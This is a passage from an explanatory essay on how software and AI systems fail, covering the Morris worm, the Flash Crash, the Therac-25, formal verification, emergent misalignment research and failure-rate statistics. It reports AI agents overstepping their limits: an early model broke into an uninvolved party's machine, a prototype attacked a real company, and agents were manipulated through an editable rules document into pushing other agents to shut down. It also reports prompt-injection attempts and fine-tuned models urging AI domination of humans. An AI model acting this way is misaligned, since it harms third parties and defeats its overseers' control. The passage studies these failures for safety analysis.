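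If one in seven copies stays for good, a machine that receives 700 copies keeps about 100 of them. If the share had been one in 70, the machine would have kept about 10 and reached 100 later. Any fixed share above zero lets copies build up for as long as they keep arriving, and every extra copy sends out more. Only a share of zero would have prevented the buildup, but it would have left the program open to the trick that Morris feared.

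The check had faults besides that ratio, though retellings tend to blame the ratio alone. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, found that several copies arriving within a few seconds of each other could all survive. A slow machine could also miss the time limit for the exchange between copies, so the check was most likely to fail on computers that the worm had already overloaded. Even a copy that had been picked to quit kept guessing passwords for a while first. So even with a ratio of zero, the worm might still have overloaded many machines. Eichin and Rochlis say it spread much faster than its author expected and that people noticed it for that reason.

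The number of machines the worm reached is uncertain. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) gives the usual figure of about 6,000, roughly a tenth of the internet. The programmer Paul Graham, who knew Morris, has written that he was there when people came up with this number by guessing that about 60,000 computers were connected and that the worm might have infected 10% of them. Spafford wrote of "thousands" in 1988 and again in his later retrospective, *A Failure to Learn from the Past*. Eichin and Rochlis pass on a report from Stanford that the worm reached most of the university's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If that is right, Stanford alone accounted for a fifth or more of the supposed 6,000, which is therefore probably too low.

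### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day.

The two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint report that September. Their account starts with a mutual fund company, which journalists identified as Waddell & Reed. To protect itself against a fall in share prices, the company set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value follows the S&P 500 index. It used a program with a simple goal, which was to keep its sales at 9% of all trading in those contracts over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

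Trading volume was usually a fair proxy for how much selling the market could absorb, but it was not that afternoon. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold very little, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster, although few buyers had appeared who would hold the contracts for long.

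Suppose, for illustration, that each contract the program sells changes hands five times in the next minute. Selling 100 contracts then creates 500 trades, and the program sells 9% of that volume, or 45 more contracts, on top of what it sells in response to other trading. Each round of extra selling is 45% as large as the one before, so the effect fades. If each contract changed hands more than 11 times, each round would be larger than the last, and the program's own sales would be enough to keep speeding it up.

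The fall spread from futures to shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved too far. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but so many systems paused that hardly any serious offers were left. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. In the futures market, an automatic safeguard halted trading for five seconds at 2:45 p.m. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

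The regulators compared the sale with one of similar size that the same company had made within the previous year, using people and several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, against about 20 minutes on 6 May. This supports the view that leaving price and time out of the goal mattered. However, traders were already nervous about Greek debt on the day of the crash, so the choice of program wasn't the only difference.

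Others have disputed how much the sale contributed to the crash. CME, which runs the futures exchange, said the sale made up less than 9% of trading while it lasted, and that more than half of it took place while prices were recovering. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing, which means trying to move the price by placing orders one intends to cancel. They said his large sell orders had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. But he had also spoofed on many other days when there was no crash.

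Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, who had the regulators' trading records, reported in the *Journal of Finance* in 2017 that high-frequency traders had not changed their pattern of trading when prices fell. This suggests that their programs did roughly the same thing on 6 May 2010 as on any other day. More than one of the proposed causes may have contributed, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of them to see how much it mattered. In each account, one trader's orders moved a price that other people's programs were reacting to, and this tight coupling left people little time to ask why the price was moving.

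### Agents that write to other agents

A pricing program can affect its rival only through the prices it sets, but AI agents can send each other text, which may contain advice, false reports or instructions. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues observed such agents as they shared channels with each other and with people trying to make them fail.

The study had six named agents, all running on OpenClaw, the program that Andrew Bird used at the gym. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had email, access to the chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine, where it could run any command and rewrite its own instructions. Twenty researchers probed the agents for two weeks, and many tried hard to make them fail.

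One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the group's Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. He added holidays with their own rules, including an "Agents' Security Test Day" on which Ash was to get other agents to shut down. When he reminded Ash of the date, it emailed another agent to try to manipulate it into shutting down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. It then shared the link with a second agent, Jarvis, without being told to, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence Jarvis too.

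In another test, a researcher told Ash and an agent called Flux to answer each other's messages and always ask a further question. The exchange went on for at least nine days. The loop was predictable, because the instruction asked for one and set no stopping point. Less predictably, the agents also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux scheduled a job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. The exchange used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, so it cost very little.

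People also misread these systems. The test was meant to reproduce an earlier incident in which two agents seemed stuck in an endless exchange and an alarmed owner took Flux down. It turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

The agents resisted some attacks. A researcher asked one of them to post a fake system update with hidden instructions for any agent that read it, which would have worked much like a worm. The agent decoded the instructions and refused, and it refused more than a dozen variations of other tricks. In a different test, two agents correctly dismissed an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over his accounts. The agents seemed to confirm each other's judgement, but both had relied on a message from the Discord account that the email said was stolen, so their agreement added almost no evidence.

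Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and say they did not estimate how often failures occur. They also didn't record every unsuccessful attack. People started most of the agents' actions, the scheduling software often broke down, and the agents had far more access than a careful owner would give them. One case shows that an agent can pass a corrupted set of rules to another, but *R* can't be estimated from this single episode, and the study did not measure how often agents pass such rules on.

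"Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations" (Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, *Science Advances*, 2025) describes a controlled experiment in which groups of language-model agents played a naming game. In each round, the researchers paired agents at random, and both agents picked a name from a list. The pair gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own recent rounds, and its instructions did not mention a wider group.

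Whole groups nevertheless settled on a single name. They also favoured some names over others, even where the same agents had shown no preference when tested one at a time without any history. A small set of agents that stuck to a different name could convert everyone else once it was large enough. A group can therefore have a bias that its members lack, and testing them individually would not reveal it. However, the stakes were trivial and the game rewarded agents for agreeing, so the result is better evidence of how a group preference can form than of how often one will do harm.

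### Links that carry warnings and repairs

The night of the worm suggests that fewer connections are not always safer. Programmers at Berkeley had worked out a first set of fixes by about five the next morning and sent them out over the network, but by then many sites had shut off their mail. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake, because the worm could still reach those sites in other ways and they could no longer receive the fixes. An early warning from Harvard, with correct advice on how to block the worm, was delayed for 20 hours because a machine that relayed mail was offline. Sites that disconnected completely did stop the worm, but they had no network.

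Connections can also let machines share spare capacity. This protects the group when the remaining machines can take on a failed machine's work, but spreads the failure when they can't. If two machines each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other would need to run at 120%, so it fails as well. If one of ten machines running at 60% fails, the remaining nine can absorb its work by going up to about 67%. But if all ten are running at 95%, losing one pushes the rest to almost 106%, and they all fail.

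The Flash Crash may have been worse because a link between two markets broke. In a 2019 study, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found signs that, shortly before the steepest fall, traders had stopped connecting the futures market with the market for a fund that tracks the same index. Normally, when futures become cheap relative to the fund, traders buy them and sell the fund, which brings in buyers from elsewhere. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive.

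AI agents can help each other too. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, while another agent, Mira, complied with the same request. After both posted summaries of their day in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira, without any person asking it to, that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them. Mira then became more cautious. Agents can also use similar channels in an attack, as OpenAI's agents did with a message board in July 2026.

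In "Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems" (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team, giving them all the same tools and budgets. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Errors grew most in teams whose members didn't communicate, because no agent caught another's mistakes.

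Much depends on whether the warning or the trouble travels faster, because a warning lowers *R* only for systems that the trouble hasn't reached yet. The worm went from the first Cornell machine to a second within about three minutes, but the fixes took half a day. By then thousands of computers were already infected, and the advice could only help repair them. The futures exchange did better because its halt was already in place and could take effect before anyone had diagnosed the problem.

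The effect of a link also depends on what it can carry. A price ceiling lets two booksellers react to each other, but only within limits. Similarly, an agent could accept another agent's warnings but not its orders. It would then benefit from a message like Doug's and ignore a constitution like Ash's. This is hard to enforce with language models because warnings and orders both arrive as text.

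## How written software and learned systems differ

A programmer can make a program accept warnings but not orders by putting the two in separate fields and writing code that never carries out anything in the warning field. Nobody can write that rule into a language model in the same way, because training sets the model's behaviour by adjusting numbers that people can't read as instructions. This difference affects how designers inspect and test a system, and how they trace and repair its faults. Written software can also surprise its designers, and one of the best-documented surprises in computing came from a program that one person wrote by hand.

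### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) that treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. Hospitals installed 11 of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner pieced together the causes from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

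The earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if something was wrong. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without explaining the figure.

The best-understood accident happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, where the machine had treated more than 500 patients in two years without serious trouble. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator was setting up an electron treatment.

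1. She typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, when she meant "e" for electrons, and filled in the rest of the form.
2. The program recorded that data entry was complete. It looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began adjusting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds, she moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen.
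4. The program was supposed to watch for edits while the magnets moved. Because it cleared a marker too early, it watched only during the first part of the delay and missed her correction.
5. A separate part of the program did read the correction, and turned the machine's turntable to the position for electrons.
6. The screen showed an electron treatment and the words "beam ready", so she switched on the beam.

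X-ray treatment needs a far stronger electron beam, because the electrons hit a metal target that gives off the X-rays. The beam now had X-ray settings, but the target was not in its path. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, along with a reading that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units prescribed. The machine often stopped for trivial reasons, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed, and the beam fired again. Later simulations estimated the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, instead of the prescribed 180. The patient died five months later.

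AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within a month. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked through her keystrokes with her until the message appeared again. The fault occurred only if the operator edited quickly, which everyone had missed. Even then, an AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

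The Therac-20 turned out to contain the same error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it, and he traced this to their unusual ways of editing the form. The machine's protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, so the error had only been a nuisance.

This was a race condition, like the one behind the AWS outage, and the computer followed its instructions throughout. Once Hager could repeat the fault, AECL could find the lines responsible and explain to the regulator why they failed. But readable code helps little unless someone reads it, and a month before the first Tyler accident, AECL had assured another hospital that its machine could not have caused a patient's injuries. Finding one error also revealed little about the rest of the program. A different software error caused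 the overdose of January 1987, and Leveson and Turner warn that fixing particular bugs is not the way to make a system safe.

### What people can prove about code

An engineer who reads code can draw conclusions about cases that nobody has tried. If a bank's program has an instruction to refuse any transfer above $1,000, it will refuse both $1,001 and $5 million, unless other code bypasses the instruction. In formal verification, engineers state what a program must do and write a mathematical proof, which a computer checks, that the program does it for every possible input.

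Random testing has exposed many bugs in compilers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built a tool that generates random programs, each with only one correct result. They ran each program through several compilers and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority, that compiler had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and translated others wrongly without any warning.

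One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved much of it correct. It also mistranslated some programs. Six of these errors came from front-end code that the proof did not cover, and two more arose because the formal description of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number. Yang and colleagues found no errors in the middle of CompCert, which the proofs covered, after about six years of processor time. The other compilers had many errors in that part.

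*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research prototypes that keep copies of data in agreement across several computers, even though each prototype had a machine-checked proof.

| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that a whole request would always arrive in one piece, and crashed when it didn't |
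| The specification | 2 | A server still passed verification after the researchers had disabled its protection against repeated requests |
| The verification tools | 3 | A tool stopped reading after one message, missed the next one saying that the prover had crashed, and reported success |

The developers of the system in the second example disputed that it was a bug, because they interpreted the specified property differently. This disagreement lends some support to the researchers' point about specifications.

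None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs there. Developers of four widely used systems without proofs had confirmed 12 protocol bugs in a single year. The comparison is loose, since those systems are larger and have many more users, but it agrees with the results for CompCert. Proof confined the surprises to places where the verified code depended on something its designers had only assumed. Fonseca and colleagues note that these connecting parts came to a few hundred lines, which is few enough for a designer to examine with great care.

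### How training sets behaviour

The makers of a learned system write a training procedure and choose the examples. For a language model, training starts with billions of numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. The model predicts the next piece of some text, and the training program measures how far the prediction was from the real text. The program calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have improved the prediction, and moves each one a little in the better direction. After a vast number of repetitions, the model predicts well. Developers then adjust the weights further, using examples of good answers or scores for completed tasks. Further training on a smaller set of examples is called fine-tuning.

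The training program is conventional software that engineers can read and check. It produces the weights, and no single weight represents a rule such as "do not cancel other people's bookings". Learned systems therefore differ from conventional software at each stage of their life.

| Stage | Conventional software | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Setting behaviour | People write instructions | Training adjusts weights until outputs fit examples or earn high scores |
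| Inspecting it | Engineers read the code | Researchers measure activity inside the model and try to interpret it |
| Reasoning from tested to untested cases | The code may show that both follow the same path | Similar cases usually get similar treatment, but no readable rule guarantees it |
| Tracing a fault | Engineers repeat it and follow the steps back to a line | Researchers compare versions of the data, prompt and model |
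| Repairing it | A change affects the parts that depend on the altered code | More training can alter answers on any subject |

A model's weights are usually fixed while it is in use, so the model Andrew Bird used had the same weights before and after it cancelled the stranger's place. When people say that an AI agent has "learned" something as it works, it is often doing what its developer trained it to do earlier, or responding to its context, the text it is currently processing. A program can also save notes and put them back into the context later, which is how the rules Ash had agreed to lasted from one day to the next.

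How to repair a problem depends on whether it comes from the context or the weights. Deleting the text that caused it removes a problem in the context, but a problem in the weights can appear for every user. Context can still have large effects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Afonin and colleagues showed models examples of bad medical or security advice without changing any weights. The models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 2% to 17% of the time.

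### Models that agree on the test and differ elsewhere

Training looks for weights that fit the examples, and usually a great many sets of weights fit about equally well. "Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning", a 2020 paper by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google, described the consequences, using a standard epidemic model as one illustration. To put numbers on it, suppose that in one epidemic each sick person initially infects 0.3 others a day and has a 10% chance of recovering each day, while in another the figures are 0.6 and 40%. In both, the number of sick people grows by about 20% a day at first, so no one could tell them apart from early case counts. But the first epidemic eventually infects about 94% of the population and the second about 58%.

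D'Amour and colleagues trained several models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The models did about equally well on the usual test, but their performance differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Neither the test nor the training procedure had given the designers a reason to prefer one model over another.

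More varied training data narrows the range of models that fit it, and designers can compare models trained from several random seeds on the cases they care about, but they still have to think of those cases. With written code, an engineer could have looked for the place where the program depended on the camera.

### Changing anything changes everything

Engineers usually build written programs from parts with limited connections, so they can change one part without affecting the others. Learned systems mix their inputs, so changing one input can change how the system uses the rest. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, summarizes this as "changing anything changes everything."

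Removing one input from a learned model can change how it uses the others, even when the model is very small. Suppose a model estimates house prices from floor area and number of rooms, measured on a common scale, and gives each a weight of 1. Large houses tend to have more rooms, and the correlation between the two inputs is 0.8. If engineers remove the number of rooms because the records are unreliable and then retrain the model, the weight on floor area rises to 1.8, since area now also stands in for rooms. A house one unit above average in area and one unit below average in rooms scored 0, the average, before the change and scores 1.8 after it.

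In this model, anyone can see the new weight and work out which houses it affects. In a model with billions of weights, people have to test for side effects, and they may not know what to test.

### Emergent misalignment

An especially surprising side effect appeared in an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in early 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. None of the examples discussed violence, politics or AI.

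The researchers then asked the model open questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. Some answers recommended crimes, praised dictators or said that AI should enslave or eradicate humans. On eight questions that the researchers had picked out, a second model classified 20% of answers as misaligned, meaning roughly harmful or hostile to people. On 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, the figure was 6%, which is the fairer estimate. When the user in the training examples said that the insecure code was for a security class, the effect largely disappeared. The code was the same, so its flaws alone had not caused the bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

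The effect replicates, though not in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein found it again in GPT-4o. Among 12 openly available models trained on insecure code, only two showed it with both random seeds tested, and three more showed it with one seed. In those three, both seeds moved the model in the same direction but only one result was statistically significant, so the seeds may have differed in degree. The two consistent cases were very large models, but size is not the only factor. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a mid-sized model, Llama-3.3-70B, went from no misaligned answers to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice.

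Schreiber and Goldstein argue that the effect is an avoidable result of training for too long. In the models that showed it, misalignment appeared late, after the model had learned an average of 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. Stopping at that point is easy and practical, and it kept most of the skill while avoiding the misalignment. But they found the safe stopping point by testing saved versions of each model on questions about harm, deception and power. A developer who expected code training to affect only code would have had no reason to ask those questions. One of their early-stopped models also did as badly as the fully trained version when they gave it hostile prompts.

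The headline rates are less solid than they appear, because a rate depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the cut-off score (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tested eight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall rate could behave badly in quite different ways. Versions trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no effect, so fine-tuning in itself did not cause the bad behaviour.

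Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) say in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that much of this was foreseeable. They used the original model's internal representations, before any harmful training, to measure how similar each of 822 test prompts was to the training data. Prompts that were more similar tended to draw worse answers after the training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour (−1 would be a perfect inverse match). Switching the format of the training data between advice and code, without changing its content, cut misalignment by about half.

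That makes the spread look far less mysterious, but the method's foresight is limited. It ranks prompts by how badly a harmful dataset will affect them, but someone must already suspect that the dataset is harmful. The correlation also comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from the model layer where it was strongest, so predictions about a single answer would be weaker.

### What researchers can read from a model

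Li and colleagues' measurements are part of interpretability research, the study of a model's internal activity to work out what it is doing. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these under two conditions, such as while the model reads harmful and harmless answers, and take the average difference. That difference is a "direction" they can add to or remove from the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

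A small change inside a learned system can greatly change its behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had a model read identical answers after a description of either a reckless or a careful speaker. The differences in the model's activations yielded a small set of directions that were similar across four subjects, including code, before any harmful training. When Nadaf removed those directions from the activations during harmful fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random set of the same size had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, without harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

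So the directions were a cause of the behaviour, not just correlated with it. But the remedy also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and three attempts to edit the behaviour out of the weights after training failed. These results come from one fairly small model. In ordinary answers, Nadaf's versions trained on insecure code did no worse than those trained on the same code presented for teaching, contrary to what Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

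A "misalignment direction" that can be used to repair one model may be useless in another, or even make it worse. Li and colleagues compared directions on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Within the same base model, the directions for bad medical advice and bad financial advice scored 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. When the researchers removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model, it became more misaligned.

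Researchers also disagree about what these directions represent. Nadaf thinks harmful training strengthens a kind of character the model could already portray. Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches completely to an evil character, because models instructed to play one behave badly regardless of how close a prompt is to the training data. Domingues and colleagues say the cause is contested and note that each explanation rests on different models and data, so nobody has tested the explanations against one another.

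Other results also suggest real but partial insight. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. In the Llama experiment with financial advice, adding a direction for honesty cut misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Anthropic researchers traced some of the internal steps behind individual answers and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

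Nobody can yet use such methods to list everything a large model might do, as an engineer could in principle with a short program. Proofs about learned systems exist, but for small ones. In 2017, researchers verified some properties of networks with 300 artificial neurons each, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Those networks had a few numerical inputs and outputs, so researchers could state what the networks must never do. Proving that an assistant never gives harmful advice would first require an exact definition of harmful advice.

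### A difference in kind, or still software?

Mikey Dickerson, the founding head of the US Digital Service, argued in Military Times that AI resembles older technology in the ways that matter. He calls it "still software", which can act only as part of a larger system of people and machines, and he thinks engineers already understand how such systems fail. His main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose operators became so used to pressing "P" that their approval no longer protected anyone. He expects the same to happen to people whose only job is to approve what an AI system does.

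In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) examined 385 faults in AI agents from 40 open-source projects. The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was data in a format that the receiving code did not expect, often where a model's output was passed to ordinary software. Changes in other software that a project depended on were second, at 21.9%. Developers can trace faults like these with logs and error messages, much as Fonseca and colleagues traced the bugs at the edges of verified programs. But the sample came from closed reports and accepted code changes, so it favours faults that developers could fix in code. It might miss cases in which a model wrote correctly formatted instructions to do something unwise.

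Sameh Abdelaziz, who spent his career in airline technology, wrote in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the attack on Hugging Face had upset assumptions he once thought basic. In his day, he said, a program did the tasks its makers designed, and if it needed access to another system, someone had to provide it. Older programs did sometimes break those rules. Robert Morris's worm got into thousands of computers in 1988 without anyone granting it access, and Norman Hardy's compiler overwrote a file that nobody meant it to touch. But Morris had written the worm's methods of entry himself, and anyone with the code could list them, whereas nobody at OpenAI wrote the method its agent used to get into the Medicare portal.

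Dickerson concedes that AI behaves probabilistically, but learned systems differ from written software mainly in being harder to explain. Even when developers remove the randomness by setting a language model to always choose its likeliest output, as Li and colleagues did, its behaviour on new inputs is just as hard to predict from the weights. The Therac-25 seemed to fail at random until Hager connected its failures to typing speed. His discovery led to particular lines of code, whereas work on emergent misalignment since early 2025 has led to several competing explanations.

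Written software and learned systems therefore seem to differ in kind for inspection and repair, at least with present methods, and in degree for testing, since nobody can test every case of either. Dickerson is right about everything around the model. The Therac-20's protective circuits worked without anyone knowing about the error in its software, and a payment limit enforced outside a model can work without anyone understanding the model. Such safeguards need something definite to check, such as the state of a beam or the size of a transfer, so it is much harder to build one that stops bad advice.

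## Testing, failure rates and the word "eventually"

If no safeguard can reliably stop a system from giving bad advice, the people who run it need to know how often it will do so. The failure rate is the chance that a given kind of unforeseen behaviour occurs in one run, or in one hour of operation. Call it *p*, and suppose for now that the runs don't affect one another. One run then goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* runs in a row go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

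1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 runs on average. The chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 runs, 63% over 10,000 runs and 95% over 30,000 runs. It is only 63% over 10,000 because some stretches contain two or three failures and others contain none. Someone who uses the system ten times a day would need more than eight years to reach 30,000 runs, but a company with 30,000 customers could reach that number in a morning. The company can therefore safely expect a failure eventually, even though most of its customers may never see one.

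### How fast the rate falls

If *p* is above zero and never changes, (1 − *p*)ⁿ shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so failure is certain over unlimited runs. But people repair systems, often before anything has gone wrong, using what they learn from tests, near misses and other people's accidents.

Suppose repairs reduce the chance of failure on run *n* to 1/(*n* + 1)², which is 1/4 on the first run, 1/9 on the second and 1/16 on the third. The chance of getting through every run without a failure is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × ⋯. Most of the factors cancel, and after *N* runs the product is (*N* + 2)/(2(*N* + 1)), which approaches one half. The system has an even chance of never failing, although every run carries some risk.

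Now suppose the repairs come more slowly, and the chance of failure at run *n* is 1/(*n* + 1). The chance of getting through *N* runs without a failure is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ⋯ × *N*/(*N* + 1), which equals 1/(*N* + 1). This approaches zero as *N* grows, so eventual failure is again certain.

| Chance of failure at run *n* | By run 10 | By run 100 | By run 1,000 | By run 10,000 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
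| Always 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |
| 1/(*n* + 1) | 91% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 100% |
| 1/(*n* + 1)² | 45% | 49.5% | 49.95% | 49.995% | 50% |

Whether the system must eventually fail depends on the sum of the chances of failure over all runs. If the sum is finite and no single run is certain to fail, the system may never fail. If the sum grows without limit, it will. The fifth step of the argument, as set out at the start, requires that the chance "does not dwindle to nothing", but the argument only needs the chance to shrink slowly enough. For example, 1/(*n* + 1) does dwindle to nothing, and failure is still certain.

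Real systems also run only a limited number of times. In the table's first row, a system retired after 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of never failing, even without repairs.

But new conditions can undo the repairs. If a company replaces its system every year, and each new version starts again with a 1/4 chance of failure and improves on the faster schedule, then each version has roughly an even chance of failing during its life. Over ten versions, the chance of at least one failure is about 99.9%. A new model, tool or connection can push the failure rate back up, and so can new users. The Therac-20 blew its fuses whenever a new class of students began using it.

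### Runs that end safely

An agent makes many attempts within one run, and the run can end before anything goes wrong. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) lists four possible results for each attempt: the agent completes the task within its limits, stops safely by giving up or calling a human, does something outside its limits, or continues to another attempt.

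Suppose each attempt has a 4% chance of completing the task, a 5% chance of stopping safely, and a 1% chance of going outside the limits. With no cap on attempts, the run ends outside the limits with probability 1/(4 + 5 + 1), or 10%. If the task is impossible, the 4% chance falls to zero and the probability rises to 1/(5 + 1), or about 17%. The agent is certain to go outside its limits only if the task is impossible, the agent never stops by itself, and nobody stops it.

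The agent's way of stopping has to work, though. In a test in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of a fault in the harness. According to Anthropic, the model tried to give up seven more times. It also looked for other routes and broke into a machine belonging to an uninvolved third party.

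These calculations assume that each attempt is independent of the others. Another Anthropic model, an internal research prototype, attacked a real company during a test and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. When researchers reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. If every further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about 94% of runs would stop within 500 actions. If one decision settles all the later ones, 5.5% would stop and the rest might never do so. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

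The same doubt applies to many copies of one model. If each of 50 agents has a 1% chance of going outside its limits and they behave independently, the chance that at least one will is about 39%. If they share the same weakness and either all fail or none do, the chance is 1%, but any failure would involve all 50 agents at once.

### What a clean record proves

So far *p* has been a known number. In practice, designers must estimate it from a record of past runs, and they hope that record contains no failures.

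If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such test series would be clean. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is lower, because that also depends on which rates were plausible before the tests. A single failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

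James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule of three to doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" The Therac-25 in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients without serious trouble before the accident of March 1986. By the rule of three, that record was consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6 in 1,000. AECL's safety analysis had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion. AECL would have needed about 750 million treatments without a failure to support that figure by testing.

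The rule also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. AECL's engineers typed too slowly to trigger the fault, so they could have tested for months without learning what happened when an operator typed quickly.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems have to be far more reliable than anyone can show by testing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 34 years, if none failed and nobody changed the software in that time.

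Butler and Finelli examined two ways around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One is a reliability growth model, which records how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, then projects the trend forward. They found that such models can't avoid the need for excessive testing. This makes sense because the trend has to hold for bugs that appear once in hundreds of millions of hours, and nobody has seen enough of those to check.

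Separate teams can also write several versions of a program, and the system can take a majority vote of their outputs. If two versions each fail on 1 input in 10,000, independently, both will fail on 1 in 100 million. But if just 1% of one version's failures coincide with the other's, both will fail on 1 in a million, which is 100 times as often. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that 27 versions of one program, written separately by students at two universities, failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

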